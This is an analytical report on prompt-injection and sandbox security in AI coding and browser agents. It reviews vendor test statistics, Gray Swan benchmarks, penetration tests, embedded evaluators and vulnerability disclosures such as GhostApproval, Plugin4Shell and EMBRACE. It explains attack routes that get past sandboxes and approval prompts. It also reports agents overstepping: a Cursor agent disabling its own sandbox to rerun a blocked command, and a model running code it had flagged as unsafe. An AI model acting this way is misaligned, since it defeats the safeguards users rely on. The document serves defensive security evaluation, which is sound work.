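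In the February results, Anthropic's updated safeguards let through slightly more attacks than the old ones, but they raised 15 times fewer false alarms in real traffic and caused less delay. With thinking off, attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded in three scenarios instead of one, and results for the two older models in the comparison also got slightly worse. These differences are small enough to be chance. Anthropic's summary compares Opus 4.6 under the new safeguards with Opus 4.5 under the old ones, so the improvement in the model hides the slight loss from the safeguards.

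For the June card, Anthropic used 129 scenarios with stronger attacks. Without safeguards, 29.7% of attempts against Mythos 5 succeeded, with at least one success in 71 scenarios. The safeguards then in use reduced this to 6.5% of attempts and 25 scenarios. Updated safeguards reduced both figures to zero, but Anthropic was still planning to deploy them to customers when it published the result.

In July Anthropic ran the test inside Claude Cowork, one of its agent products. With auto mode on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios. With the automated reviewer and the probes turned off, which the product doesn't allow, attacks on Opus 5 with thinking succeeded in 11 scenarios, so the result with auto mode on was due more to the product's defences than to the model.

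The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* draws a much larger conclusion from this zero than the test can support. If a share q of all such scenarios is breakable within ten attempts, the chance that a random sample of 129 contains none of them is (1 − q)^129, which falls to 5% when q is about 2.3%. The result is therefore compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate anywhere from zero to about 2.3%. Dividing 3 by the number of scenarios approximates this upper bound, but less accurately for small samples. A perfect score on the 14 computer-use scenarios would leave an upper bound of about 19%.

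Basing this bound on the number of scenarios is safer than basing it on the number of attempts. Dividing by the 1,290 attempts would give a bound of 0.23%, ten times lower, but would treat the ten attempts at each scenario as independent evidence. That is risky because the computer-use results show that successes can cluster heavily in a single scenario.

Ten attempts are also too few to reliably find an attack that rarely works. If an attack on some scenario works once in 100 tries, ten attempts will miss the weakness about 90% of the time, compared with about 13% for 200 attempts, the number used in the coding test.

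The most serious limitation is the source of the attacks. Anthropic selected the scenarios, so they aren't a random sample of what an agent meets on the web, and the bound applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. In July the company described the test as adaptive. In September it dropped that word and explained that it had generated the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and reused them on later models. The July attacks probably had the same origin. If so, nobody in this test was trying to get past auto mode in particular. Anthropic's zero with auto mode therefore probably comes from a fixed set of known attacks, and the company warns in the July card that such sets can give "a false sense of security".

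The September test had 110 scenarios. With auto mode on, no attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, which gives an upper bound on the attack success rate of about 2.7% of scenarios for each model. One attempt out of 1,100 succeeded against Fable 5, after a switch to Opus 4.8.

With auto mode and the probes off, 29 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. Most of these again came after the older model, Opus 4.8, took over. That happened in about 120 attempts, and 20 of them (roughly one in six) succeeded, compared with less than 1% when Fable 5.1 handled the whole session. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios.

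Anthropic called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" in *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, published when it launched Opus 4.5. The July result of zero is good evidence that auto mode stops a particular collection of strong attacks, but it gives Anthropic no reason to withdraw that statement. The Decoder notes that OpenAI has also said the problem may never be fully solved.

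### What the tests leave out

The cards contain no figure for Claude Code as most people now use it. Anthropic doesn't name the harness in its coding test, and it reports results with probes but not with auto mode, the usual default. The Trajectory Labs test did cover auto mode, and no attack succeeded. But Anthropic hasn't reported how auto mode does against the stronger version of Shade, which succeeded in 12.8% of attempts on Fable 5.1 when probes were the only defense.

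The July and September cards give browser-use results with no protection and with auto mode, but none with the probes alone. Claude Cowork runs the probes even when auto mode is off, so a customer who turns auto mode off can't find out how much protection remains.

The coding rates may also overstate the danger in some installations, because an injection counts as successful if the model follows the planted instruction, even if a sandbox would prevent the harm. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the successful coding attacks a sandbox would have contained, or how serious they were. It also doesn't report how often probes interrupt harmless coding work, which matters because users tend to switch off a protection that raises many false alarms.

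One set of coding and computer-use results was wrong because Gray Swan had labelled some runs of the Claude 5 models as "without thinking" when a changed default setting had turned thinking on. For Opus 5 without thinking, the July card gives a computer-use attempt rate of 0.39%, with 1 of 14 scenarios broken, while the September card gives 3.57% and 4 of 14. The later test also allowed fallback to older models, which could have contributed to the rise. But Opus 5's rate with thinking fell from 0.54% to 0.18% between the two cards, so the labelling error probably explains most of the rise. Anthropic disclosed the mistake, but a customer who read only the July card would conclude that turning thinking off made no difference.

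Anthropic explains some of its omissions. It gives no results for Fable 5.1 with thinking turned off because users can't turn it off. It left live bug-bounty results out of the July card because that programme was still being set up. In September, when it asked another Claude model to review the part of the card about the new model's alignment, it said that it generally withholds material to avoid revealing commercially sensitive information, drawing attention to ways of misusing the model, or publishing claims that it can't support. The concern about misuse would justify keeping the attack texts secret, but it is harder to see how it would apply to the name of the harness, the severity of successful attacks or the rate of false alarms.

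### Why percentages from different vendors cannot be ranked

OpenAI's best-known injection figure for Codex is the 0.7% error rate of its automated reviewer. That rate measures something almost entirely different from the 12.80% for Fable 5.1 in coding, so the gap between them doesn't show that Codex is far safer.

| Published figure | What the percentage counts | Attacks | Protection in the test |
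|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, coding, 12.80% | Attempts that made the model follow the attacker | Shade, trained on the same 40 scenarios | Probes |
| Anthropic, browser, 0% | Attempts that succeeded in Claude Cowork | Texts first made to work on Opus 4.7 | Probes and automated reviewer |
| OpenAI, Codex, 0.7% | Unsafe actions that the reviewer allowed | Synthetic cases in three categories | Automated reviewer |

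OpenAI's figure is 9.8% when all attack categories count, 14 times as high as when only some do. Anthropic's results also vary between tests. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic gave attackers 100 attempts per environment and reported that 1.4% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. In a February test with ten attempts per scenario and probably the same safeguards, the rate for Opus 4.5 was 0.21%. Because one company's figures for the same model can differ about sevenfold between tests, a buyer can learn very little from a similar gap between two companies' figures.

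The prompt-injection sections of Anthropic's cards include OpenAI and Google models only in the results of a shared Gray Swan benchmark. The test conditions differ, because Gray Swan tests Claude without its injection-specific safeguards but tests other vendors' models through public services that may include such safeguards.

Running Anthropic's coding test on Codex wouldn't produce a fair ranking either. Gray Swan developed the test's attacker against Claude models, so it would probably do worse against an equally secure OpenAI model. For a fair comparison, the tester would have to train a separate attacker against each product for the same length of time, then run both on the same tasks with each product's default protections on.

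## Testing by outside parties

Outside researchers have published many attacks on code-executing agents, but they usually have only the access that any customer has. The evaluators who now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI have deeper access, but they mostly study other matters, such as whether models deceive their developers, rather than whether a stranger's repository can take over a customer's laptop. One team did have the source code for the two proprietary agent systems it attacked, but its paper, *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026), doesn't name the products.

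Before relying on an outside test, a buyer needs to know who chose it, what the testers had access to and who decided what to publish.

| Outside test | Who chose it | What the testers could use | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic studies, such as those by Ji and colleagues and Yang and colleagues | The researchers | The products, much as customers get them | The researchers |
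| Trajectory Labs' test of auto mode | Anthropic commissioned it | Models with and without an automated reviewer | Anthropic reported the results |
| Gray Swan's competition and benchmark | Gray Swan, government institutes and developers | Models in simulated tasks | The partners published the competition; Anthropic published the benchmark scores below |
| Bug bounty for Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic and Gray Swan | Models with their names hidden | Anthropic reported the results |
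| IBM's penetration tests | Not stated | Source code and an isolated copy of the system | IBM's researchers, without product names |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Evaluator and developer agree on the scope | Internal models and documents | The evaluator, subject to redactions |

Academic researchers ran most of the public tests of actual products, including the studies that found much higher error rates for automated reviewers than the vendors publish. Those researchers picked their own tasks, but they had to work without access to some information, such as the source code of auto mode.

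Results can also lose their context when other writers repeat them. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites a study by Maloyan and colleagues for attack success rates of 50–80% against coding agents including Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. The survey doesn't specify whether these are percentages of attempts or of scenarios.

Vendors sometimes report only how much effort went into outside testing. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's system card for the original GPT-5 said that more than 400 external testers spent over 5,000 hours red teaming the model, or trying to make it misbehave. A buyer can't tell from those numbers whether any of the testers succeeded.

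### The Gray Swan competition

The main public comparison of vendors' models comes from a competition run by Gray Swan, which also makes the Shade attacker. Its partners were the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 had the agent use tools for tasks such as shopping or healthcare, 15 had it work on code, and 8 had it operate a graphical interface.

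In a blog post for Gray Swan, Dziemian (2026) reports that 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models. The participants had to hijack the agent without the user noticing. They succeeded at least sometimes against every model.

More capable models weren't reliably harder to hijack. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was both highly capable and highly vulnerable. Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several families. Dziemian and colleagues take this as a sign of a basic weakness in how these models follow instructions. This is what we would expect if, as David C argues, language models have no built-in division between instructions and information.

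The competition tested models in simulated settings, not the products people buy. In the tool-use scenarios, a second language model or a pre-written response replaced the real tool. The results therefore don't show how often an attack would get past the sandbox and approval prompts in Claude Code or Codex.

CAISI considers such competitions a "unique way" to assess how secure AI systems are under attack. Their main advantage is that people can invent new attacks during the test. CAISI had concluded from earlier experiments that tests of agent hijacking need to be adaptive, because a system that resists known attacks may have other weaknesses.

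The developers' involvement makes the competition less independent. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta helped design the scenarios, and CAISI describes several AI labs as partners in publishing the paper. Dziemian and colleagues also give each lab the data on attacks against its own models. This helps the lab fix weaknesses, but if the lab trains a model on the data, a good score on similar attacks would be weaker evidence that the model resists new ones.

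Only the two government institutes receive the full dataset. Other researchers can get the competition software and 95 attacks that worked on a Qwen model but not on any closed model. They can run similar tests, but they can't use those attacks to check the results for Claude or GPT.

### Benchmark scores

Gray Swan and its partners used another competition to build a benchmark with 28 new scenarios, again covering tool use, coding and computer use. It contains 1,130 attacks, about 40 per scenario, that had worked on several models. The attacks are meant to cause irreversible harm, such as stealing private data, destroying files or making payments. Anthropic writes in the card for Claude Sonnet 5 that "we selected" these attacks, but doesn't make clear whether "we" means the company or the whole partnership.

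The score is the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts. Anthropic published these results in July 2026:

| Model | Chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
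| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

In September, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on the benchmark, which implies a score below 2.0% if the test hadn't changed.

A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, and at least one of fifteen attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time. If the attempts were independent, the second figure would be about 38%, so the weaknesses probably cluster in certain scenarios, as in Anthropic's computer-use tests.

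With only 28 scenarios, small differences between models mean little. If the score is an average across scenarios, Opus 5's 2.0% could come from a single scenario where an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts 56% of the time, with no successful attacks in the other 27. A modest change in that one scenario would then erase its lead over Mythos 5.

The gap between Claude and the other vendors' models is much larger. Differences in safeguards are unlikely to explain it, because Claude ran without its extra protections while the other models may have had theirs. But the benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, so a good score may not carry over to new ones. When describing the benchmark, Anthropic gives no assurance that its models weren't trained on similar attacks. Other developers also helped build the benchmark and may have had the same opportunity to train on such attacks.

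Trajectory Labs' results without an automated reviewer show the same ranking. Together, the two tests are good evidence that recent Claude models resist this kind of attack better than OpenAI's models did at the time. However, Anthropic published both sets of results, so confirmation from someone with no stake in the ranking would be valuable. The ranking applies only to the models, not to the products Claude Code and Codex.

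Gray Swan has tested at least one other developer's model with Shade. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the test. Gray Swan collected 85 sessions with coding agents and personal assistants, then replayed each one on the new model from the point where an attacker could have planted text. That point had to be somewhere any attacker could reasonably reach. An attack counted as successful if the model accomplished the attacker's goal, which had to be achievable in one turn.

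The report warns against comparing the result with other models' scores, because replaying a session on a different model can cause unexpected behaviour and because Gray Swan had trained the attacker against Claude.

### The Sonnet 5 bug bounty

For one week before the June 2026 card, expert red-teamers competed for prizes by attacking Sonnet 5 and other models. Anthropic and Gray Swan hid the models' names so that participants couldn't deliberately go easier on one company. Four of the 11 new scenarios covered tool use, four covered coding, and three covered computer use. Unlike the benchmark, this test was live, so participants could change their attacks after seeing a model's response.

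The attack success rate was 0.19% for both Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, 1.41% for Sonnet 4.6, 3.08% for GPT-5.5 and 6.66% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The highest rate in the contest was 14.29%. In coding, the rate was 0.1% for Sonnet 5, 0.41% for Opus 4.8 and 3.3% for Sonnet 4.6. In tool use, no attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded, but some on Sonnet 5 did. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were not in the contest because Anthropic had withdrawn them in response to a US export-control directive.

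Anthropic describes the 0.19% as a share of "unique attacks" in one place and as a share of all valid chat attempts in another. These shares could differ considerably if people submitted the same attack repeatedly.

Each participant could submit only one successful attack per scenario against each model. The rate therefore reflects how hard it was to find a working attack, including all the failed attempts. It doesn't measure how often an attack works once found, which is what matters when an attacker plants the same text in many repositories.

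A week is also a short time to look for attacks. In Anthropic's coding test, the automated attacker Shade succeeded in more than half of the scenarios against Opus 4.8. The scenarios differ from those in the contest, but the results suggest that a low success rate for human experts doesn't rule out a much higher one for a well-trained automated attacker.

Anthropic treats the contest results as a lower bound on the robustness of its products, because it tested the models without product defences. This is reasonable if the product only adds protection. But a product's harness also adds tools and instructions, and Feng and colleagues found that the same model could cause harm much more often in one harness than in another. Someone would have to attack the finished product to find out whether the lower bound holds.

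### Penetration tests with access to the code

The IBM researchers attacked complete systems, including the software around the model. Their 2025 tests covered a platform on which users build their own agents and an assistant that finds and fixes bugs reported on GitHub. For the assistant, they had the application's code, a diagram of its infrastructure and a copy running in an isolated environment. They say this access saved time, but that a determined attacker could have worked out similar information from outside.

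| Kind of weakness | Bug-fixing assistant | Agent-building platform |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | People with no right to change the code could influence the assistant's proposed fix | The tests concentrated on other weaknesses |
| Human approval | Reviewers could miss planted instructions that the model could read | One route ran code without involving the model |
| Limits on commands | The filter allowed commands that could run other programs | Few limits, by design |
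| Isolation | Attackers could run code on the host platform and reach copies of other repositories | Attackers could run system commands, with unrestricted outgoing connections |
| Stored data | Sensitive data was within reach | Internal information was exposed, and data persisted between sessions |

The platform's developers had assumed that users would add suitable safeguards before deploying their agents. When the testers asked the model to write and run a program that gave them remote control, it identified the code as possibly unsafe but ran it anyway. The testers could also bypass the model through a debugging interface. Even perfect resistance to prompt injection wouldn't have blocked this route, and none of the model benchmarks could have revealed it.

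The assistant's developers had relied heavily on user consent. They argued that users who tagged a bug report for the assistant were "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". Eykholt and colleagues reject this argument because a person can't meaningfully consent to instructions they can't see. The developers had also trusted the company's existing cloud security, but its monitoring didn't flag the attack, because the agent's actions came from a trusted internal service.

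Eykholt and colleagues recommend four layers of protection:

- a sandbox that treats all code run by the agent as untrusted and allows only approved outgoing connections
- access rules that depend on the user, the repository and the task
- checks on what goes into the model and what comes out
- logs that record the agent's reasoning and observations as well as its actions

The study is evidence that closed development and formal security reviews don't guarantee a safe agent, but two systems are too few to show how common these weaknesses are. The paper doesn't name the vendors. The team regularly tests both internal and external systems, so one or both products may have been IBM's own, in which case testing them wouldn't count as third-party testing. Eykholt and colleagues reported the flaws to those responsible but don't state whether anyone fixed them.

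To find out whether the security of agents had improved since the tests, they also reviewed OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, as it stood in February 2026. They found many more built-in defences, but its main session still ran outside a sandbox by default. Because OpenClaw is a different product, the review can't show whether the two products tested earlier have become safer.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

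Both companies agreed in autumn 2026 to let outside evaluators work on their premises. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. METR's six-member team uses company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

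In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

| Agreement | Access | Subject | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Risks from Anthropic's models and its safety practices | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
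| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within agreed limits | Whether models try to subvert training or control | OpenAI can redact and request delays; Apollo can explain the limits of its work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behaviour | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
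| METR and Goodfire at OpenAI | Within an agreed scope | Part of a programme on alignment, safeguards and monitoring | OpenAI can redact and request delays |

None of these subjects is the security of Claude Code or Codex on a customer's computer. OpenAI's programme includes safeguards and monitoring, so some findings could be relevant to Codex, but the detailed plans from Apollo Research and Transluce concern model behaviour. The emphasis was the same a year earlier, when OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described third-party assessments as a way to check claims about "critical safety capabilities and mitigations" in its most advanced models.

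The evaluators have a good reason to concentrate on what happens inside the companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that outsiders often tested only the final model, shortly before its release. Such a test could not have caught the July incident in which OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's servers, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Buyers, however, need to know about the released product. To assess that, an evaluator would need access to details such as the source code of auto mode or the version of the isolation engine in each vendor's cloud.

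Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims, as independent auditors do in other industries. Apollo designed this approach for the risk that models covertly work against their developers, but it would suit product security well, because a claim that commands can't write outside a folder is much easier to test than a claim about a model's intentions.

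Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms in the most detail. OpenAI approves the staff, provides the equipment and pays for computing, but doesn't pay Transluce. It also decides on requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. The unredacted report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

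Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the programme falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to give them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work essential. The right also helps readers, who can't otherwise tell whether an evaluator found no problem or wasn't allowed to look for one.

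Anthropic redacted parts of a METR report on how much AI speeds up the company's own research. The chair of a UK parliamentary committee asked why, and White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company had removed commercially sensitive information. White declined to give the committee the missing text but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

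Evaluators can reduce this problem by stating whether the redacted information was important to their conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, based on a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that none was, except where it notes otherwise. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment, but they don't have to guess whether a company removed the most damaging findings.

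### Audits and tests of hacking ability

A compliance audit checks whether a company has suitable security controls and follows them. In an adversarial test, someone tries to defeat the protections. For a SOC 2 report, an independent accounting firm assesses a company's controls against a set of criteria. These always include security, and the company can add others, such as privacy or availability. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months.

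In a SOC 2 audit, the auditor might check that managers approved each employee's access to production systems, or that the vendor removed access when people left. An outside attacker would have trouble checking either, so the audit is useful to a customer who entrusts code to the vendor's cloud. But the auditor doesn't have to test whether the agent follows instructions planted in a repository. The report may not cover the agent, because the vendor defines which system the auditor examines.

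A company with well-run controls could still sell an agent with the weaknesses that Eykholt and colleagues found. Some auditors look at penetration-test reports as part of their evidence, but an audit alone won't show how hard anyone tried to break the agent.

Some outside security tests measure how well a model can attack other systems. Anthropic's Opus 5 card, for example, includes results from the UK AI Security Institute on simulated computer networks. These results are relevant to misuse but don't show whether an attacker can hijack the model.

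## Vulnerability reports and how vendors answer them

Vendors can respond very differently to the same flaw. *GhostApproval*, published by the cloud-security company Wiz in July 2026, describes a flaw that affected six coding agents. Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed it. Anthropic replied that the flaw was outside Claude Code's threat model. Augment and Windsurf still had no fix more than four months after Wiz reported it.

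Three more reports came out by the end of October, each covering several vendors' products. Together, the four reports name 11 products. The reports and the press coverage describe 12 fixes but list a CVE number or security advisory for only five. A customer who watched only for advisories could have missed the other seven.

### Which protections failed

In GhostApproval, an agent followed a link in the project folder and edited a file somewhere else on the computer. Approval prompts should have let users stop this, but they failed in different ways. Claude Code, Cursor and Google's Antigravity showed a prompt before the edit, but it named the link instead of the file it pointed to. Claude Code's prompt left out the real file even though the model had correctly identified it in its reasoning. Amazon Q Developer and Windsurf changed the file before the user could respond, so the buttons they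 showed could only undo the edit. Augment showed no prompt.

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven findings by Pillar Security, where all three work, in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In four of them, the agent stayed within its sandbox and wrote a file inside the project, where it had permission to write. A program outside the sandbox later ran the file or loaded it as settings. OpenAI tells Codex users to treat changes to scripts and build steps as sensitive, but that advice is little help when an editor or one of its extensions acts on the file automatically, as happened in Cursor and Antigravity. One of the Cursor flaws involved hook settings in the format of a rival product, Claude Code.

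The other three findings had different causes. Sandboxed agents in Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI could reach a privileged background service, which would do things the agent wasn't allowed to do. Antigravity's sandbox on macOS permitted anything its rules didn't block. Codex treated a command as safe because its name looked read-only, without checking how the agent was using it. OpenAI gives a similar reason for letting its staff run certain commands outside the sandbox, so a buyer might ask how Codex now decides that a command is read-only.

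AIR's *Plugin4Shell* concerns plugins, which add tools and instructions to an agent. A marketplace can pin a plugin to one reviewed version so that nobody can change the code afterwards. Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned version but didn't check that they had received it, so whoever controlled the plugin's repository could substitute other code. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) notes that GitHub's documentation described pinned installations as immune to such changes.

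The fourth report, EMBRACE, comes from Forever Security and covers the browsers that many coding tools now include for previewing web apps and reading documentation. Vendors had given web pages in these browsers powers that an ordinary browser withholds. *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a page in Cursor could get the agent to run an attacker's code, a page in Copilot could display a false address, and a local page in Codex, VS Code or Claude Desktop could read files across the whole computer. Codex did not limit local pages to the project folder, and the limit in VS Code and Claude Desktop had a gap.

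Cursor's sandbox blocked the attacker's command at first. The agent then switched the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. The user still had to approve the command, which took one keypress.

### How the vendors answered

The dates for EMBRACE in the table come from KIberblick's *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* (2026), a German-language article. Cohen and colleagues don't give the dates of their reports or of the fixes. All dates are in 2026.

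| Report | Product | Reported | Fixed | CVE number or advisory | Vendor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GhostApproval | Amazon Q Developer | 5 March | 27 May | CVE-2026-12958 and a bulletin | Thanked the finder and explained how to update |
| GhostApproval | Cursor | 27 February | 5 June | CVE-2026-50549 | Accepted |
| GhostApproval | Antigravity | 26 February | 22 May | Google was considering a CVE number | Accepted |
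| GhostApproval | Claude Code | 14 February | Disputed | None | Outside the threat model |
| GhostApproval | Augment | 12 and 14 February | Not by 8 July | None | Acknowledged the report and promised an update |
| GhostApproval | Windsurf | 2 March | Not by 8 July | None | Acknowledged the report on 23 June |
| Pillar, background service | Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Not given | Yes | One advisory | Accepted |
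| Pillar, three other findings | Cursor | Not given | Yes | Two advisories, one with CVE-2026-48124; one CVE number pending | Accepted |
| Pillar, command list | Codex | Not given | Version 0.95.0 | CVE number pending | Paid a bounty for a high-severity flaw |
| Pillar, two findings | Antigravity | Not given | Not stated | None listed | Valid, but downgraded as difficult to exploit |
| Plugin4Shell | Claude Code | June | 16 June | None | Confirmed the fix to the finder |
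| Plugin4Shell | Codex | June | By 12 August | None | Named the change in its changelog |
| Plugin4Shell | GitHub Copilot | June | Not by 17 September | None | None reported |
| Plugin4Shell | Gemini CLI | June | No fix planned | None | Google is retiring the product |
| EMBRACE | Cursor | 10 September | 1 October | None | No reply to the finder |
| EMBRACE | GitHub Copilot | Fixed before the finder reported it | 13 October | None listed | Found and fixed it independently |
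| EMBRACE | Codex | 27 July | Not by 29 October | None listed | No reply to the finder; told the press it was working on a fix |
| EMBRACE | VS Code | 10 September | Not by 29 October | None listed | Declined, citing the trust prompt |
| EMBRACE | Claude Desktop | 23 July | Unclear | None listed | Declined, but accepted another company's report of the same flaw |

Some of these fixes were slow. Amazon, Cursor and Google took between 83 and 98 days to fix GhostApproval, which Wiz describes as prompt. Windsurf took 113 days just to acknowledge the report. Cursor fixed its browser flaw in three weeks. Anthropic fixed Plugin4Shell faster still. AIR contacted the vendors in June, and Anthropic released the corrected version of Claude Code on June 16.

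But customers had little chance of noticing that last fix. According to Digital Matters, the release notes for the corrected version have nine entries, and none mentions the plugin check. OpenAI's changelog for Codex does list the change, as "Verify Git plugin SHA checkouts", which an expert might recognize as a security fix. Cursor fixed its browser without publishing an advisory or even a version number, so a company that delays updates can't tell whether its copy is safe. Amazon did much better with GhostApproval. It published a bulletin, named the corrected version, and explained that most installations would update automatically unless the customer's network prevented it.

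No vendor handled reports consistently well or badly, so a buyer can't safely predict a vendor's next answer from its last one. Cursor obtained CVE numbers for GhostApproval and for one of Pillar's findings, then fixed the EMBRACE flaw without replying to the people who had found it. OpenAI paid Pillar a bounty but never answered Forever Security. Anthropic fixed the plugin flaw within about two weeks but rejected the GhostApproval report within a day.

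*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the check missing from Gemini CLI takes only one line of code, but Google won't add it to a product it is retiring. According to Digital Matters, Google is retiring Gemini CLI for most users, which implies that some will keep a product with a known flaw, no fix and no advisory.

The outcome of the Pillar findings is less clear than press coverage suggests. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* says that three vendors patched and that Google "downgraded its two and moved on". But the four products come from three companies, so Google must also be one of the three that patched, presumably because of the shared finding that included Gemini CLI. Cohen and colleagues list one advisory for that finding but don't say which company issued it, or whether Google has since fixed the two Antigravity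 flaws.

Other researchers had similar experiences. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) covers eight flaws in seven coding agents, four of them unpatched when the article appeared in September. Cymulate, another security company, complains in *When AI Tools Become the Backdoor* that one vendor paid a bounty but gave the fix a low priority, and that most of the others closed its reports without serious technical discussion. This is only Cymulate's account, and a vendor may have had better reasons than it gave.

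### The dispute over trust

Anthropic and Microsoft rejected vulnerability reports, saying the user had already agreed to trust the project. Claude Code asks for this agreement in its trust dialog, and VS Code has a similar prompt called Workspace Trust. Anthropic told Wiz that GhostApproval "falls outside our current threat model" because the user had trusted the folder and then approved the edit.

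The vendors' position has some merit, because an attacker who has persuaded someone to trust a malicious project could simply put harmful code in its tests, which the agent would run with the user's rights unless a sandbox was on. Fixing a more elaborate attack would then do little for the user's safety, so vendors concentrate on preventing anything dangerous from happening before the user decides whether to trust the project. Anthropic's conduct partly fits this reasoning, since it patched the flaws Sonar described in the trust dialog itself.

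Wiz replies that people can't consent to something the product hides from them. A user who approves a change to a project's settings file hasn't agreed to a change to the file that controls who can log in to the computer. Wiz says it doesn't have the definitive answer, but notes that "the majority of vendors" chose to fix the flaw. Its table shows that three of the six had done so, which makes a majority only if Augment and Windsurf, whose fixes it lists as in progress, also count.

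Gal Weizman, who wrote up EMBRACE for Forever Security, went further, telling Zorz that the trust prompt gives "zero protection" because everyone accepts it. "Not trusting a project inside an AI harness makes it unusable," Weizman said. Weizman offers no figures for how many users accept, and a prompt can still help someone who didn't expect to be opening a stranger's code. But if refusing makes the product useless, acceptance is weak evidence that the user considered the risk.

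Most of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command that the prompt displayed accurately, which supports Weizman's position more than Wiz's. Correcting the file name in a prompt is worth doing because it would give careful users a fair chance to notice the danger, but most people would probably have clicked "approve" anyway.

The argument from trust is weakest where the product is supposed to provide further protection. A user might trust a folder but turn on a sandbox because the project's code could still be harmful. If the sandbox then fails, the user's earlier decision to trust the folder doesn't excuse the failure. The vendors mostly seem to agree, since they fixed five of Pillar's seven sandbox findings. AIR's finding is similar. The marketplace was supposed to provide one exact version of the plugin, and the user's trust in that version couldn't extend to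 different code. Anthropic and OpenAI both fixed the problem.

Trust is also a weak defence for a vendor whose agent runs unattended. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* describes research on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex in automated workflows on their vendors' own GitHub repositories. The researchers showed that an attacker could run code on machines the vendors managed and steal credentials. They blamed default configurations, which customers could have copied. If the vendors' own engineers left their agents exposed this way, it seems unreasonable to expect ordinary customers to recognize the danger.

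Google classed both of Pillar's Antigravity findings as valid security vulnerabilities and praised the reports, but lowered their rating because it thought the flaws would be difficult to exploit. For one of them, it explained that an attacker would need to deceive the user or rely on the user trusting a repository that contained a prompt injection. This is more transparent than rejecting the reports, because the flaws stay on record and others can dispute the rating. They might well do so, since developers often download code from strangers and ask an agent to set it up.

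Vendors don't always apply their threat models consistently. Anthropic declined a Claude Desktop report that Forever Security filed on 23 July, but accepted one that Noma Security filed the next day, which KIberblick describes as equivalent. The different outcomes may have come from the reports' wording or from who read them, so a rejection doesn't necessarily reflect a considered company policy.

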